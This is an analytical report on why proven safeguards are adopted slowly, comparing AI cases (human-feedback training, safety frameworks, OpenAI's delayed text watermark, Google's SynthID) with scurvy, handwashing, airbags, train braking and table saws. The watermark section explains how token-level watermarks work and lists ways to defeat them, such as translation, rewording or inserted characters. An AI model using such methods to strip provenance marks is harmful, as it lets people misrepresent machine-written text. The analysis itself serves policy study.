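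Companies had a strong commercial reason to hurry. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. It made the models worse at certain standard tests, but the researchers repaired most of the damage by mixing in some of the original training data. The speed of adoption therefore shows how fast companies adopt something that improves the product, but is little evidence of what they would have done for safety alone.

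Frontier safety frameworks spread even faster, even though they don't make any product better. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to have them two years after the first one appeared, whereas model documentation took nearly seven years to go from a paper to a law.

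Adopting a framework demands little of a company at first. The company writes a document, chooses its own danger thresholds and faces the heaviest demands only if a model reaches one. METR's count of what the frameworks contain fits this explanation fairly well. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and a process for updating the policy, but only eight state when the company would stop developing a model, and only seven commit to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. Eleven promise to protect model weights, which is expensive to do properly but easy to promise. Several companies have since weakened the most demanding part, the pledge to pause.

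The cases so far have such different start and end points that their delays can't be ranked:

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine medical procedures, Balas and Boren | Landmark trial | Half of patients receive the procedure | 15.6 years on average |
| Five cancer-control practices, *So what?* | Publication | Implementation | 13 to 21 years |
| Responsible AI papers in code, Septiandri and colleagues | Publication | Someone stars or copies the code | About 1 year |
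| Responsible AI papers in patents, Septiandri and colleagues | Publication | First citation in a US patent | 8 years or more |
| Training from human feedback | 2017 paper | Default in OpenAI's developer service | 4 years 7 months |
| Frontier safety frameworks, METR | First company's policy | Twelve companies have one | About 2 years |

AI companies have advantages over hospitals. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) attributes the wide use of AI research partly to the habit of publishing code and ready-made models, which a company can adapt with its own data and little programming. There are also very few frontier developers to persuade. However, both fast cases are successes picked out in hindsight. Human feedback had an obvious relative advantage, in Rogers's terms, and a framework was easy to start. A filter on dangerous requests has neither advantage, so two to six years is probably an optimistic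 estimate of its normal delay.

Even a short delay can matter when products change quickly. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, nine months after its researchers published work on training language models from human feedback. Another year and a half passed before models trained that way became the default.

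## Which ready safeguards went unused in other fields?

Individual cases can explain why people waited to adopt a safeguard, which an average such as the 17-year estimate cannot. Five cases from outside AI are well documented: citrus juice against scurvy, hand disinfection in maternity wards, airbags, automatic train braking, and table saws that stop when they touch skin. In all five, most of the people at risk went without the safeguard for years or decades after someone first showed that it could work, and most table saws still lack the stopping feature. The people who resisted these safeguards usually had better reasons than those given in popular accounts.

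### Lemon juice against scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and on long voyages it could kill most of a crew. On one ship in George Anson's voyage around the world in the 1740s, it killed at least 380 of 510 men.

James Lancaster commanded the East India Company's first voyage in 1601, and the crew of his own ship drank lemon juice and largely escaped scurvy. Lloyd (1963), in a history of the disease, writes only that some bottles of lemon juice happened to be on board, though people now often describe the voyage as a deliberate experiment in which the other three ships went without. The result on one ship was a good reason to run a test but hardly proof of a cure, and the first controlled test came 146 years later.

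In May 1747, James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, tested six of the usual scurvy treatments on twelve sailors with the disease, giving each treatment to two men. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind published the result in a book in 1753, and a year later the navy's medical authority, the Sick and Hurt Board, rejected a proposal to supply crews with fruit juice. The Admiralty did not order lemon juice for the fleet until 1795, 42 years after Lind's book.

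The board's caution was reasonable, at least for the first thirty years. It received many suggestions about scurvy, and lemon juice was an old one. Lind had tested the fruit on two men, had no theory of why it worked, and recommended it along with vegetables that would probably have done little.

Storage was a bigger problem. Fresh fruit cured scurvy but didn't last on a long voyage, so Lind proposed a concentrate called "rob", which cooks made by warming the juice for hours. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin C. Naval surgeons who tried the rob saw no benefit, and they were probably right.

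Citrus also had a rival remedy for scurvy in malt wort, a drink made from malt that was cheap and kept well. Its famous backer, James Cook, lost remarkably few men to disease and credited the wort, but his crews more likely owed their health to strict discipline and the fresh vegetables they took on along the way. Malt contains almost no vitamin C, as Lloyd points out, yet it displaced citrus in the eighteenth century. Lind did little to stop this. In 1772, after trying the wort on 130 patients, he called it nourishing and "well adapted" to people with scurvy.

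Better records eventually settled which scurvy remedy worked. During the American War of Independence, naval surgeons began to count cases systematically, and their figures were evidence against the older remedies. Then, in 1793 or 1794 (accounts differ), ships carrying lemon juice preserved with alcohol reached India without scurvy after more than four months at sea. Gilbert Blane, a physician who had joined the board, used this result to persuade the Admiralty to adopt lemon juice. In the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars, the large naval hospital at Haslar received only two patients with scurvy.

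Cost explains little of the delay. The navy would have had to buy the juice, but it was losing trained crews and had a great deal to gain from the cure. For most of those 42 years, it lacked a version that still worked after months in a barrel.

The navy later lost much of what it had learned. Even after 1795 some sailors still fell ill because the juice weakened in storage, according to the BBC's *James Lind*. In the 1860s the navy kept issuing juice but switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Nobody knew which part of the juice prevented scurvy, so nobody could tell that the limes had less of it. Few people noticed the effect at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews ate fresh food more often. When scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 despite its lime juice, many doctors concluded that citrus had never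 prevented the disease, and some blamed tainted meat. The science recovered only after 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced scurvy in guinea pigs by restricting their diet.

### Hand disinfection in Vienna

Lind's evidence came from two men, but a century later Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, had evidence from thousands of patients. Doctors and medical students staffed the hospital's First maternity division, and midwives staffed the Second. Women in the First Division died far more often of puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying something from the corpses they dissected to the women they examined. In May 1847 he ordered them to scrub their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime before entering the ward.

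Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, gives the deaths for the last full year before the order and the first full year after it:

| Year | First Division (doctors) | Second Division (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 women died (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The death rate in the midwives' division also roughly halved, so something besides the doctors' cleaner hands may have reduced deaths. But if the First Division's rate had fallen only by the same proportion, it would have been about 5.5% in 1848, more than four times the actual figure.

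The fall in deaths was much the same over longer periods. Puerperal fever killed 9.9% of the women in 1841–1846 and 1.8% between June 1847 and February 1849. A comparison with a single bad year could have exaggerated the change, because the monthly death rate varied substantially before the order, as *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality* notes.

This was far better evidence than most doctors of the time had for anything they did, but they still had reasons for doubt. Semmelweis said that invisible matter from corpses was killing women, but he could not say what it was or how it acted, because nobody had yet shown that germs cause disease. Women also caught the fever in places where nobody dissected corpses, which seemed to contradict his theory. Semmelweis was also slow to publish. Colleagues put short reports in medical journals in 1847 and 1848, but his own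 full account did not appear until 1861, fourteen years after the discovery. It attacked other doctors, which probably made them less willing to accept his findings.

Some of the doctors' resistance had less to do with evidence. Chlorinated lime was cheap, but it stung, and they had to wash their hands in it before every visit to the ward. They also had to accept that they had been killing their patients. Handwashing would have helped mothers in a charity ward, who paid no fees and had no say in how doctors worked.

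The wait ended after Semmelweis's death in 1865, when other researchers supplied the missing mechanism. In 1867 Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, published results from operations that used carbolic acid to kill germs, and in 1879 Louis Pasteur described bacteria in women with puerperal fever.

Hospitals everywhere have since adopted hand hygiene, but many staff still skip it. Erasmus and colleagues reviewed 96 studies in 2010 and found that hospital staff cleaned their hands on a median of 40% of the occasions when guidelines required it. Doctors (32%) did worse than nurses (48%). Campaigns have since raised the rate in many hospitals, although people also wash more when they know someone is counting. No one doubts the mechanism any more, so the remaining problem is implementation. Busy people have to do a small, dull task dozens of times a day, and they never see the infections they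 prevent.

### Airbags

Seat belts have a similar weakness, because they protect only the people who fasten them. In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. So the department turned to "passive restraints", which work without any effort from the occupant. Car makers' two main options were an airbag and an automatic belt attached to the door.

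General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, estimated that passive restraints such as airbags could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. These figures appear in Justice Byron White's Supreme Court opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which also recounts how the government repeatedly changed its mind about requiring such restraints.

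The department first proposed to require passive restraints in 1969, and by 1972 it had settled on a deadline of August 1975. Until then, car makers could install an "ignition interlock", which stopped the engine from starting until the front-seat belts were fastened, and most did. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned any standard that relied on it.

That episode made the next Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, wary. In 1976 he found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected widespread public resistance. He wanted a trial with up to 500,000 cars first. Brock Adams, who took over in 1977, thought the trial unnecessary and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. In 1981, under Secretary Andrew Lewis, the department delayed this order and then rescinded it. By then the government had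 issued about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject.

The department had a serious argument for rescinding the rule. In 1977 it had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked, so the rule might cost the country about $1 billion and save few extra lives. NHTSA also feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against later safety rules, as the interlock nearly had.

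But this was an argument against detachable belts, and the department had not considered requiring airbags instead. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the department had not adequately explained why it dropped the standard, and must either reconsider the standard or keep it. Insurers, including State Farm, had brought the challenge. They paid for injuries and had the money to go to court. Crash victims had much more at stake but no comparable organisation.

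The rule came back in stages. In 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered manufacturers to phase in passive restraints from the 1987 model year, unless states with two thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws that met certain conditions. Too few states did. Manufacturers could still use automatic belts instead of airbags, and some vehicles were exempt for longer. In a brief about a Chevrolet Blazer crash that left a person quadriplegic, the U.S. Department of Justice noted that vehicles of that type could still comply with ordinary belts and a warning system. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

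The supporters were mostly right. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. But the sceptics had reason to doubt the estimates. Airbags saved about 2,800 people in 2017, far fewer than the 12,000 a year forecast in 1977 for passive restraints, partly because most people now wear belts. Early airbags also inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 200 people, many of them children. A trial of the size Coleman wanted might have exposed that danger sooner.

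### Automatic train braking

In August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that automatic control could have prevented the crash. The modern version, positive train control (PTC), tracks each train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

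The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended positive train control (PTC) for half a century. The board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer but need not follow. PTC was on the board's first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The NTSB (2021) reported that by the time the railways finished installing PTC, the board had investigated 154 accidents that it would have prevented, the last of them in 2019. These accidents killed 305 people, according to *Trains*, and injured about 6,700, according to *Metro Magazine*.

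Fifty years is a high estimate of the delay, however. In 1969 a railway could already install equipment that stopped a train at a red signal, but the radio and satellite systems that make PTC practical across a large network came much later.

The main objection was cost. The Federal Railroad Administration, which set out the final rule in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), expected railways to spend about $5.5 billion installing the system on 69,000 miles of track and 30,000 vehicles, plus about $820 million a year on upkeep. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the agency estimated the present value of 20 years of safety benefits at between $440 million and $674 million, depending on the discount rate, which was less than the cost of one year of upkeep.

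BLET, the train drivers' union, nevertheless told its members that the agency's analyses "clearly show a benefit". The analyses did show a benefit, but it was far smaller than the cost.

A rough calculation from the accident record supports the same conclusion. The 305 deaths occurred over about 50 years, or about six a year. Dividing $820 million by six gives about $137 million for each death prevented, before counting installation. At the time, the Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at about $6 million. Including injuries and damage would narrow the gap but still leave it large.

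Railways had other arguments too. A study commissioned by their trade association found that PTC would bring them no substantial business benefits and could take money from other safety technology, Progressive Railroading (2010) reported. Main-line collisions had also fallen by 91% between 1975 and 2018, mostly without PTC, according to federal figures in Trains. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, had supported the technology for years but repeatedly expressed reservations about requiring it immediately.

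On 12 September 2008, a commuter train at Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Positive train control (PTC) would have prevented the collision, according to the NTSB's *Most Wanted List 2015* (2015). Congress responded within weeks with a law requiring the system by the end of 2015. Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, estimated that the mandate cost $12.5 billion. He found no analysis of its costs and benefits, or of alternatives, in the hearings and committee reports.

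Congress later moved the deadline to 2018, and for some railways to 2020. In the meantime, a train driver in New York fell asleep in December 2013 and took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph, killing four passengers. Derailments near Philadelphia in 2015 and at DuPont, Washington, in 2017 killed eleven more. The railways met the final deadline of 31 December 2020.

Supporters can fairly reply that a count of past deaths understates the risk of a much worse accident, such as a collision that releases chlorine in a city. But such accidents would have to be far more frequent or deadly than those on record to justify the cost. On the figures available in 2008, the regulator's reluctance was reasonable, and Congress may well have required spending that would have saved more lives elsewhere.

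### Table saws that stop on contact

Cost-benefit analysis favoured the table-saw safeguard, but the rule requiring it still failed. A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and about 30,000 Americans a year go to hospital emergency departments after touching the blade. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented SawStop, which runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger changes the signal. The change releases a spring that jams an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds and drops below the table, and the user usually gets only a small cut.

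Gass began showing a prototype of his table-saw safety system in August 2000, according to Patterson Belknap's *Divided Fourth Circuit Panel Slices Up* (2015). In July 2001 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission gave his company an award and called the technology "available and feasible" (CPSC, 2001). No major manufacturer bought a licence. Ryobi nearly agreed in 2002 to pay 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 8% if the rest of the industry joined (Hackaday, 2017). Gass and two colleagues asked the commission in 2003 to require such systems on all table saws, and in November 2004 they started selling their own.

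The manufacturers gave their reasons in a letter from their trade association, the Power Tool Institute (2006). They had seen only a prototype, with no long-term record of use. Wet wood could set off the brake, and each false alarm would cost the owner $69 to $89 for a cartridge and perhaps up to $150 for a blade. Gass wanted an 8% royalty, refused to cover manufacturers' losses if the device failed, and insisted on owning any improvements they made. The manufacturers also argued that the device would not prevent kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back and can pull a hand into the blade too fast for the brake to prevent serious injury.

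These were sensible objections to a new device, even if they came from an interested party. But the manufacturers had another worry that they left out of the letter. At a meeting of defence lawyers in 2001, a lawyer for Black & Decker described a hypothetical lawsuit over SawStop. According to Hackaday, Gass took this to mean that if the industry adopted the device, courts might treat every saw without it as defective. Refusing the device also carried a legal risk. In 2010 a man who had injured his fingers won $1.5 million from the maker of Ryobi saws after arguing that its saw should have had this kind of protection, as McKenna (2010) reported.

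SawStop also accused manufacturers of an illegal boycott. An appeals court let part of the claim proceed in 2015 (Justia, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*), but SawStop lost an appeal in 2018.

The technical objections weakened with time. By 2023 SawStop's brake had fired more than 7,000 times without a severe injury, according to company data cited in the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Manufacturers had relied instead on better blade guards, which a voluntary industry standard required from 2010. The commission found no significant fall in injuries between 2010 and 2021, even as saws with the new guards became the majority. Many users took the guards off. A one-year study in 2017, which the manufacturers stressed, suggested a much lower risk with the new guards, but an effect that large should have appeared in the national figures.

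The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in 2023. A saw would have to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe representing a finger moved into the blade at one metre per second. The commission estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It also expected the cheapest saws, then selling for less than $150, to cost $400 or more.

As with airbags, the person who pays for the brake is often the person it protects, and buyers could reasonably disagree about whether it was worth the price. Saws caused roughly 35 emergency-department injuries a year for every 10,000 in use, so a saw that lasts ten years has about a 3.5% chance of causing one. If the brake prevents 90% of the harm and adds $500 to the price, it pays for itself when an average injury costs more than about $16,000, including pain and lost work. A person who has lost a finger would probably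 call that cheap, but a careful hobbyist who uses the saw twice a year might not. Many of those who wrote to the commission wanted the technology on sale but not compulsory.

Patents became the most serious objection. In 2017 SawStop obtained an order that barred Bosch from importing a competing saw. In February 2024 it offered to give one important patent to the public if the rule took effect, but three months later it sued Felder, a manufacturer whose different system the commission had cited as evidence of competition. *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"*, by commissioners Feldman and Dziak, argued that the lawsuit revealed the company's true intentions. *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, objected that the commission had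 not properly estimated licensing costs or the burden on small businesses.

By August 2025 Feldman was chairing the commission and announced that it would drop the rule along with several others. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, according to the Federal Register notice (2025). To revive the rule, the commission would have to start again with a new proposal. A consumer group objected that blade injuries, including about 4,000 amputations, cost society more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. Competition may do more than regulation from here, but perhaps not soon, because SawStop's key patent lasts until 2033, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*.

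### Why famous cases mislead

All five safeguards worked, which is largely why people still tell these stories. Popular histories rarely cover boards that were right to ignore a useless cure, so we can't tell from these cases how often delay is a mistake.

Suppose an organisation receives 100 proposals, of which 20 would work, and delays all of them. Delay was the right decision for 80. If historians later write only about the other 20, their readers will conclude that waiting is always wrong.

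Whether to adopt an unproven measure depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that it works, the net benefit *B* if it does, and the loss *C* if it doesn't. Adopting beats waiting, on average, when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *p* is 20%, *B* has to be more than four times *C*. Famous cases are good evidence that *B* can be very large, but they provide almost no evidence about *p* because the sample leaves out the failures.

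Some of those failures appear in these five stories. The navy adopted malt as a remedy for scurvy before 1795, but it didn't work. Car makers quickly adopted the ignition interlock, and Congress banned it almost at once. The saw industry adopted new blade guards, but the commission could detect no difference. Each measure had respectable supporters and looked plausible at the time. An authority that accepted every such proposal would have saved lives with lemon juice, but it would also have spent a lot of money and lost a lot of goodwill on measures that didn't work.

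Hindsight also makes safeguards seem ready earlier than they were. Lemon juice seems to have been ready in 1747 because we know which of Lind's six treatments contained vitamin C. The Sick and Hurt Board did not know this, and the form of juice it could store was useless. Delay may also look more common than it is, because historians have little to explain when everyone installs a safeguard promptly.

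Five successes chosen afterwards can show what causes delay, but not how often each cause operates or how often the people who waited were right. A fairer sample would start with all the proposals, such as every scurvy cure sent to the board in the 1750s or every recommendation the NTSB made in a given year, and track which ones proved worth adopting.

| Safeguard | Ready | Evidence then | Who would pay | Who would benefit | Main objections | What ended the wait |
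|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus juice | 1747, but hard to store | Two patients in a controlled trial | The navy | Sailors and the navy | Stored juice failed; many rival cures | Better records and a scurvy-free voyage; ordered in 1795 |
| Hand disinfection | 1847 | First Division deaths fell from 11.4% to 1.3% | Doctors, in time, sore hands and reputation | Mothers | No accepted mechanism; no full account until 1861 | Germ theory, from the 1860s |
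| Airbags | Mid-1970s | Some use on the road; forecasts of thousands of lives saved | Car makers and buyers | Occupants and insurers | Cost; public resistance; belts that owners could detach | Insurers' court victory in 1983, new rule in 1984, law in 1991 |
| Train braking | 1969 in basic form, modern systems much later | Investigations of preventable crashes | Railways | Passengers and crews | Costs far above estimated safety benefits | Chatsworth crash and law in 2008; completed in 2020 |
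| Table saws | Prototype in 2000, on sale in 2004 | Demonstrations; later, thousands of real activations | Manufacturers and buyers | Saw users | Royalties, false alarms, price, patents | Nothing yet; federal rule withdrawn in 2025 |

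## Do cost and competition block safeguards?

Automatic train braking would have cost the railways billions of dollars, while most of the benefit would have gone to passengers and crews. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. According to the incentive explanation for slow adoption in AI, companies face this problem and also compete with less careful rivals. If this explanation is right, companies will adopt safeguards that are cheap or improve the product, and adopt the others only when forced. The best-documented test is OpenAI's text watermark, which the company left unused for about three years after it was ready.

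### What the company gains and what everyone gains

A company that considers only its own interests adopts a safeguard when

*bH* + *P* > *C*

Here *H* is the expected harm the safeguard avoids (its probability times its size), and *b* is the fraction of that harm the company would have borne. *P* is outside pressure, meaning whatever the company would lose by refusing, such as contracts, staff or money paid in fines. *C* is the safety cost. For society as a whole, the safeguard is worth having whenever *H* is greater than *C*, which is a much easier test to pass.

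Suppose a filter costs a company $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $1 million. Without outside pressure, even a company with careful, well-meaning staff would turn the filter down, because it would spend $2 million to save itself $1 million. Society would then miss out on a net benefit of $8 million.

Liability can make the filter worth buying. The other $9 million of harm falls on strangers, and the company would gain from buying the filter if it expects courts to make it pay for more than $1 million of that harm. The same is true if going without the filter would displease a regulator or a large customer enough to cost the company more than $1 million. If engineers get the cost of the filter below $1 million, the company has reason to buy it without outside pressure.

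Pressure can also be too strong. If a filter costs $2 million and prevents only $1 million of harm, it will still be installed if the public is angry enough, and society will be $1 million worse off. Congress may have done something similar when it required automatic train braking after the Chatsworth crash.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose liability has raised the company's share of the avoided harm to $3 million. With no competitors, it would adopt the filter and gain $1 million. But it has one identical rival, and some customers dislike the filter. If only one company adopts it, customers worth $2 million move to the other. The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting.

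| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **A does not adopt** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both 0 |

A does better without the filter whatever B does. If B adopts it, A gets 2 without the filter and 1 with it. If B doesn't, A gets 0 without the filter and loses 1 with it. The same is true for B, so neither adopts the filter, although both would be better off if both did. A rule requiring both companies to use the filter would fix this, because customers couldn't switch to a company without it.

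The result depends on how many customers leave. If their business were worth less than $1 million, each company would adopt the filter whatever the other did. Competition therefore blocks a safeguard only when the business lost to rivals is worth more than the safeguard's net benefit to the company. People who say competition makes safety impossible are assuming that this loss is large.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI takes everything. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the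 enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*, the leader can keep its safety level *d* higher than the follower's and still just win. If the enmity between the teams is *e*, the follower will cut its own safety level, *s*, to overtake as long as it values winning at that level more than letting the leader win more safely (*s* > (1 − *e*)(*s* + *d*)). It stops cutting at *s* = (1 − *e*)*d*/*e*, which leaves the leader with a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%.

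In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races between hostile teams are the most dangerous, and adding teams can increase the danger. Information about rivals' progress also raises the risk, because a team that knows its rival is just behind has a reason to skimp on safeguards.

So far, the model has described the AI market poorly. Several companies compete in it and release new AI systems every few months, and none has won permanently. The model also assumes that safety always slows companies down, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. It is most useful as a warning about what companies might do if they believed one of them was about to win permanently.

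### Inconvenience

Safeguards can inconvenience a company as well as lose it money and customers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has proposed a looser version of the private rule, in which companies will use sufficiently reliable alignment techniques if the pressure to do so outweighs the inconvenience. Some of that pressure comes from a company's own leaders and employees. Similar pressure already gets companies to spend money on animal welfare and on reducing their environmental damage.

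Most of Shlegeris's examples of inconvenience wouldn't appear in a company's accounts. A technique might require engineers to write training code in an unfamiliar programming language, which could be as good as the usual one but would lack all the existing libraries. It might need people to label data by hand, and machine-learning researchers tend to avoid methods that involve managing labelers. It might require an independent red team whose objections managers have to take seriously.

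On this view, good techniques can go unused in three ways. A company may feel so little pressure that it ignores even an easy technique. This would surprise Shlegeris, who thinks almost any leading company could be persuaded to do fairly easy things. A company may also care somewhat but find the technique too awkward to use. Or the technique may make its models so much worse or more expensive that it won't adopt the technique even under heavy pressure. Campaigners can put pressure on an indifferent company, and engineers can make an awkward technique easier to use. A technique that makes models uncompetitive needs either more research or pressure on all the competitors at once.

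### OpenAI's watermark

Chatbots write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates with some randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, the chatbot makes these choices using a number calculated from a secret key and the preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow the pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the approach in 2022 while working on safety at OpenAI.

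On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but hadn't released it. Staff had debated it for about two years, and it had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an insider told the newspaper (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). According to The Decoder's (2024) summary of the same report, the method was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text to check.

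OpenAI had asked the public and its users about detection in April 2023. People around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT's users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, considered these figures the most important part of the story. He argued that a determined cheat could switch to another company's model, so a company that watermarked alone would lose business without stopping the cheating.

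That 30% estimates the business a company would lose by adopting alone, which is the quantity that matters in the payoff table. It is probably too high, because people often don't do what they tell surveys they will do, and using ChatGPT less is very different from leaving it. But even a third of that loss would have been a lot to give up for a measure that brought OpenAI almost no revenue.

OpenAI gave different reasons in public. On the day of the newspaper's report, it updated *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) to say that its watermark survived light paraphrasing but that bad actors could trivially defeat it. They could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask for a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. OpenAI also feared that detection would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing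 aid. Even a low rate of false positives would produce many wrong results across a large volume of text.

The first of these objections has held up well. When OpenAI finally published test results in October 2026, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Still, many students who paste in an AI-written essay will not change that many words, so the watermark would catch some of them.

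The worry about false accusations is also fair. OpenAI's figures assume that the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 student essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. It could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more essays that were written with AI.

The objection about non-native speakers is weaker than it looks. Schools without a watermark detector can still buy software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that such software may have higher false-positive rates for non-native speakers. Withholding the watermark didn't protect those students from suspicion, and may have left them with a less reliable test.

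The reported internal discussions also fit a commercial motive better than a purely technical one. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI staff met in early June 2024 to discuss the watermark and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They wanted a plan by autumn to influence public opinion and legislation on the subject, because otherwise "we risk credibility as responsible actors".

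### Google went ahead

Google DeepMind put a similar method, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. The program draws several candidates for the next token from the model's list and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each round, the secret key determines whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winner of the tournament becomes the next token. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a passage, which should come to about one half for ordinary text and somewhat more for watermarked text.

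Dathathri and colleagues tested watermarking's effect on quality by sending a random share of real Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed between the two models by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test on a small model, watermarking increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

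A text watermark therefore adds almost no computing time and barely affects quality. OpenAI held back because of how customers might react or because it doubted the benefit. Google's experiment is weak evidence about customers' reactions, because it compared ratings of individual answers and did not measure whether people left after learning about the watermark.

Google adopted the measure despite facing the same competitors as OpenAI, so competition did not make adoption impossible. Google may have expected to lose fewer users. It may also have received more of the benefit, because recognising machine-written text is useful for its search engine.

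### The law arrives

The European Union then changed the incentives for all providers. Article 50 of its AI Act requires them to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. By then, about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on how to comply, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the European Commission (2026). Companies had until 2 December to bring their older models into compliance (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). Just before that deadline, Jonniaux (2026) told French readers in *AI Act* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produced.

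OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October 2026, about three years after it reportedly had one ready. ChatGPT users in the EU would get it by default over the following weeks. Elsewhere, only businesses buying access to certain models could switch it on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the release as a response to the law and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

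So OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only where the law required it. Technical limits can't explain that choice, since customers anywhere could opt in. Fear of losing users could explain it, but so could a sincere belief that the watermark did more harm than good. The survey makes the fear of losing users more plausible, because its question was about what users would do if a rival had no watermark. In Europe, the main rivals now have to mark their text too.

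OpenAI's treatment of images supports the same conclusion. The company began attaching signed labels to images in 2024, added Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026 and extended the watermark to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It took all these steps before the European duty took effect, though the later ones only shortly before. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to mark audio and images, and it considered them riskier than text. Fewer of its customers probably needed to pass off generated images as their own work than generated text.

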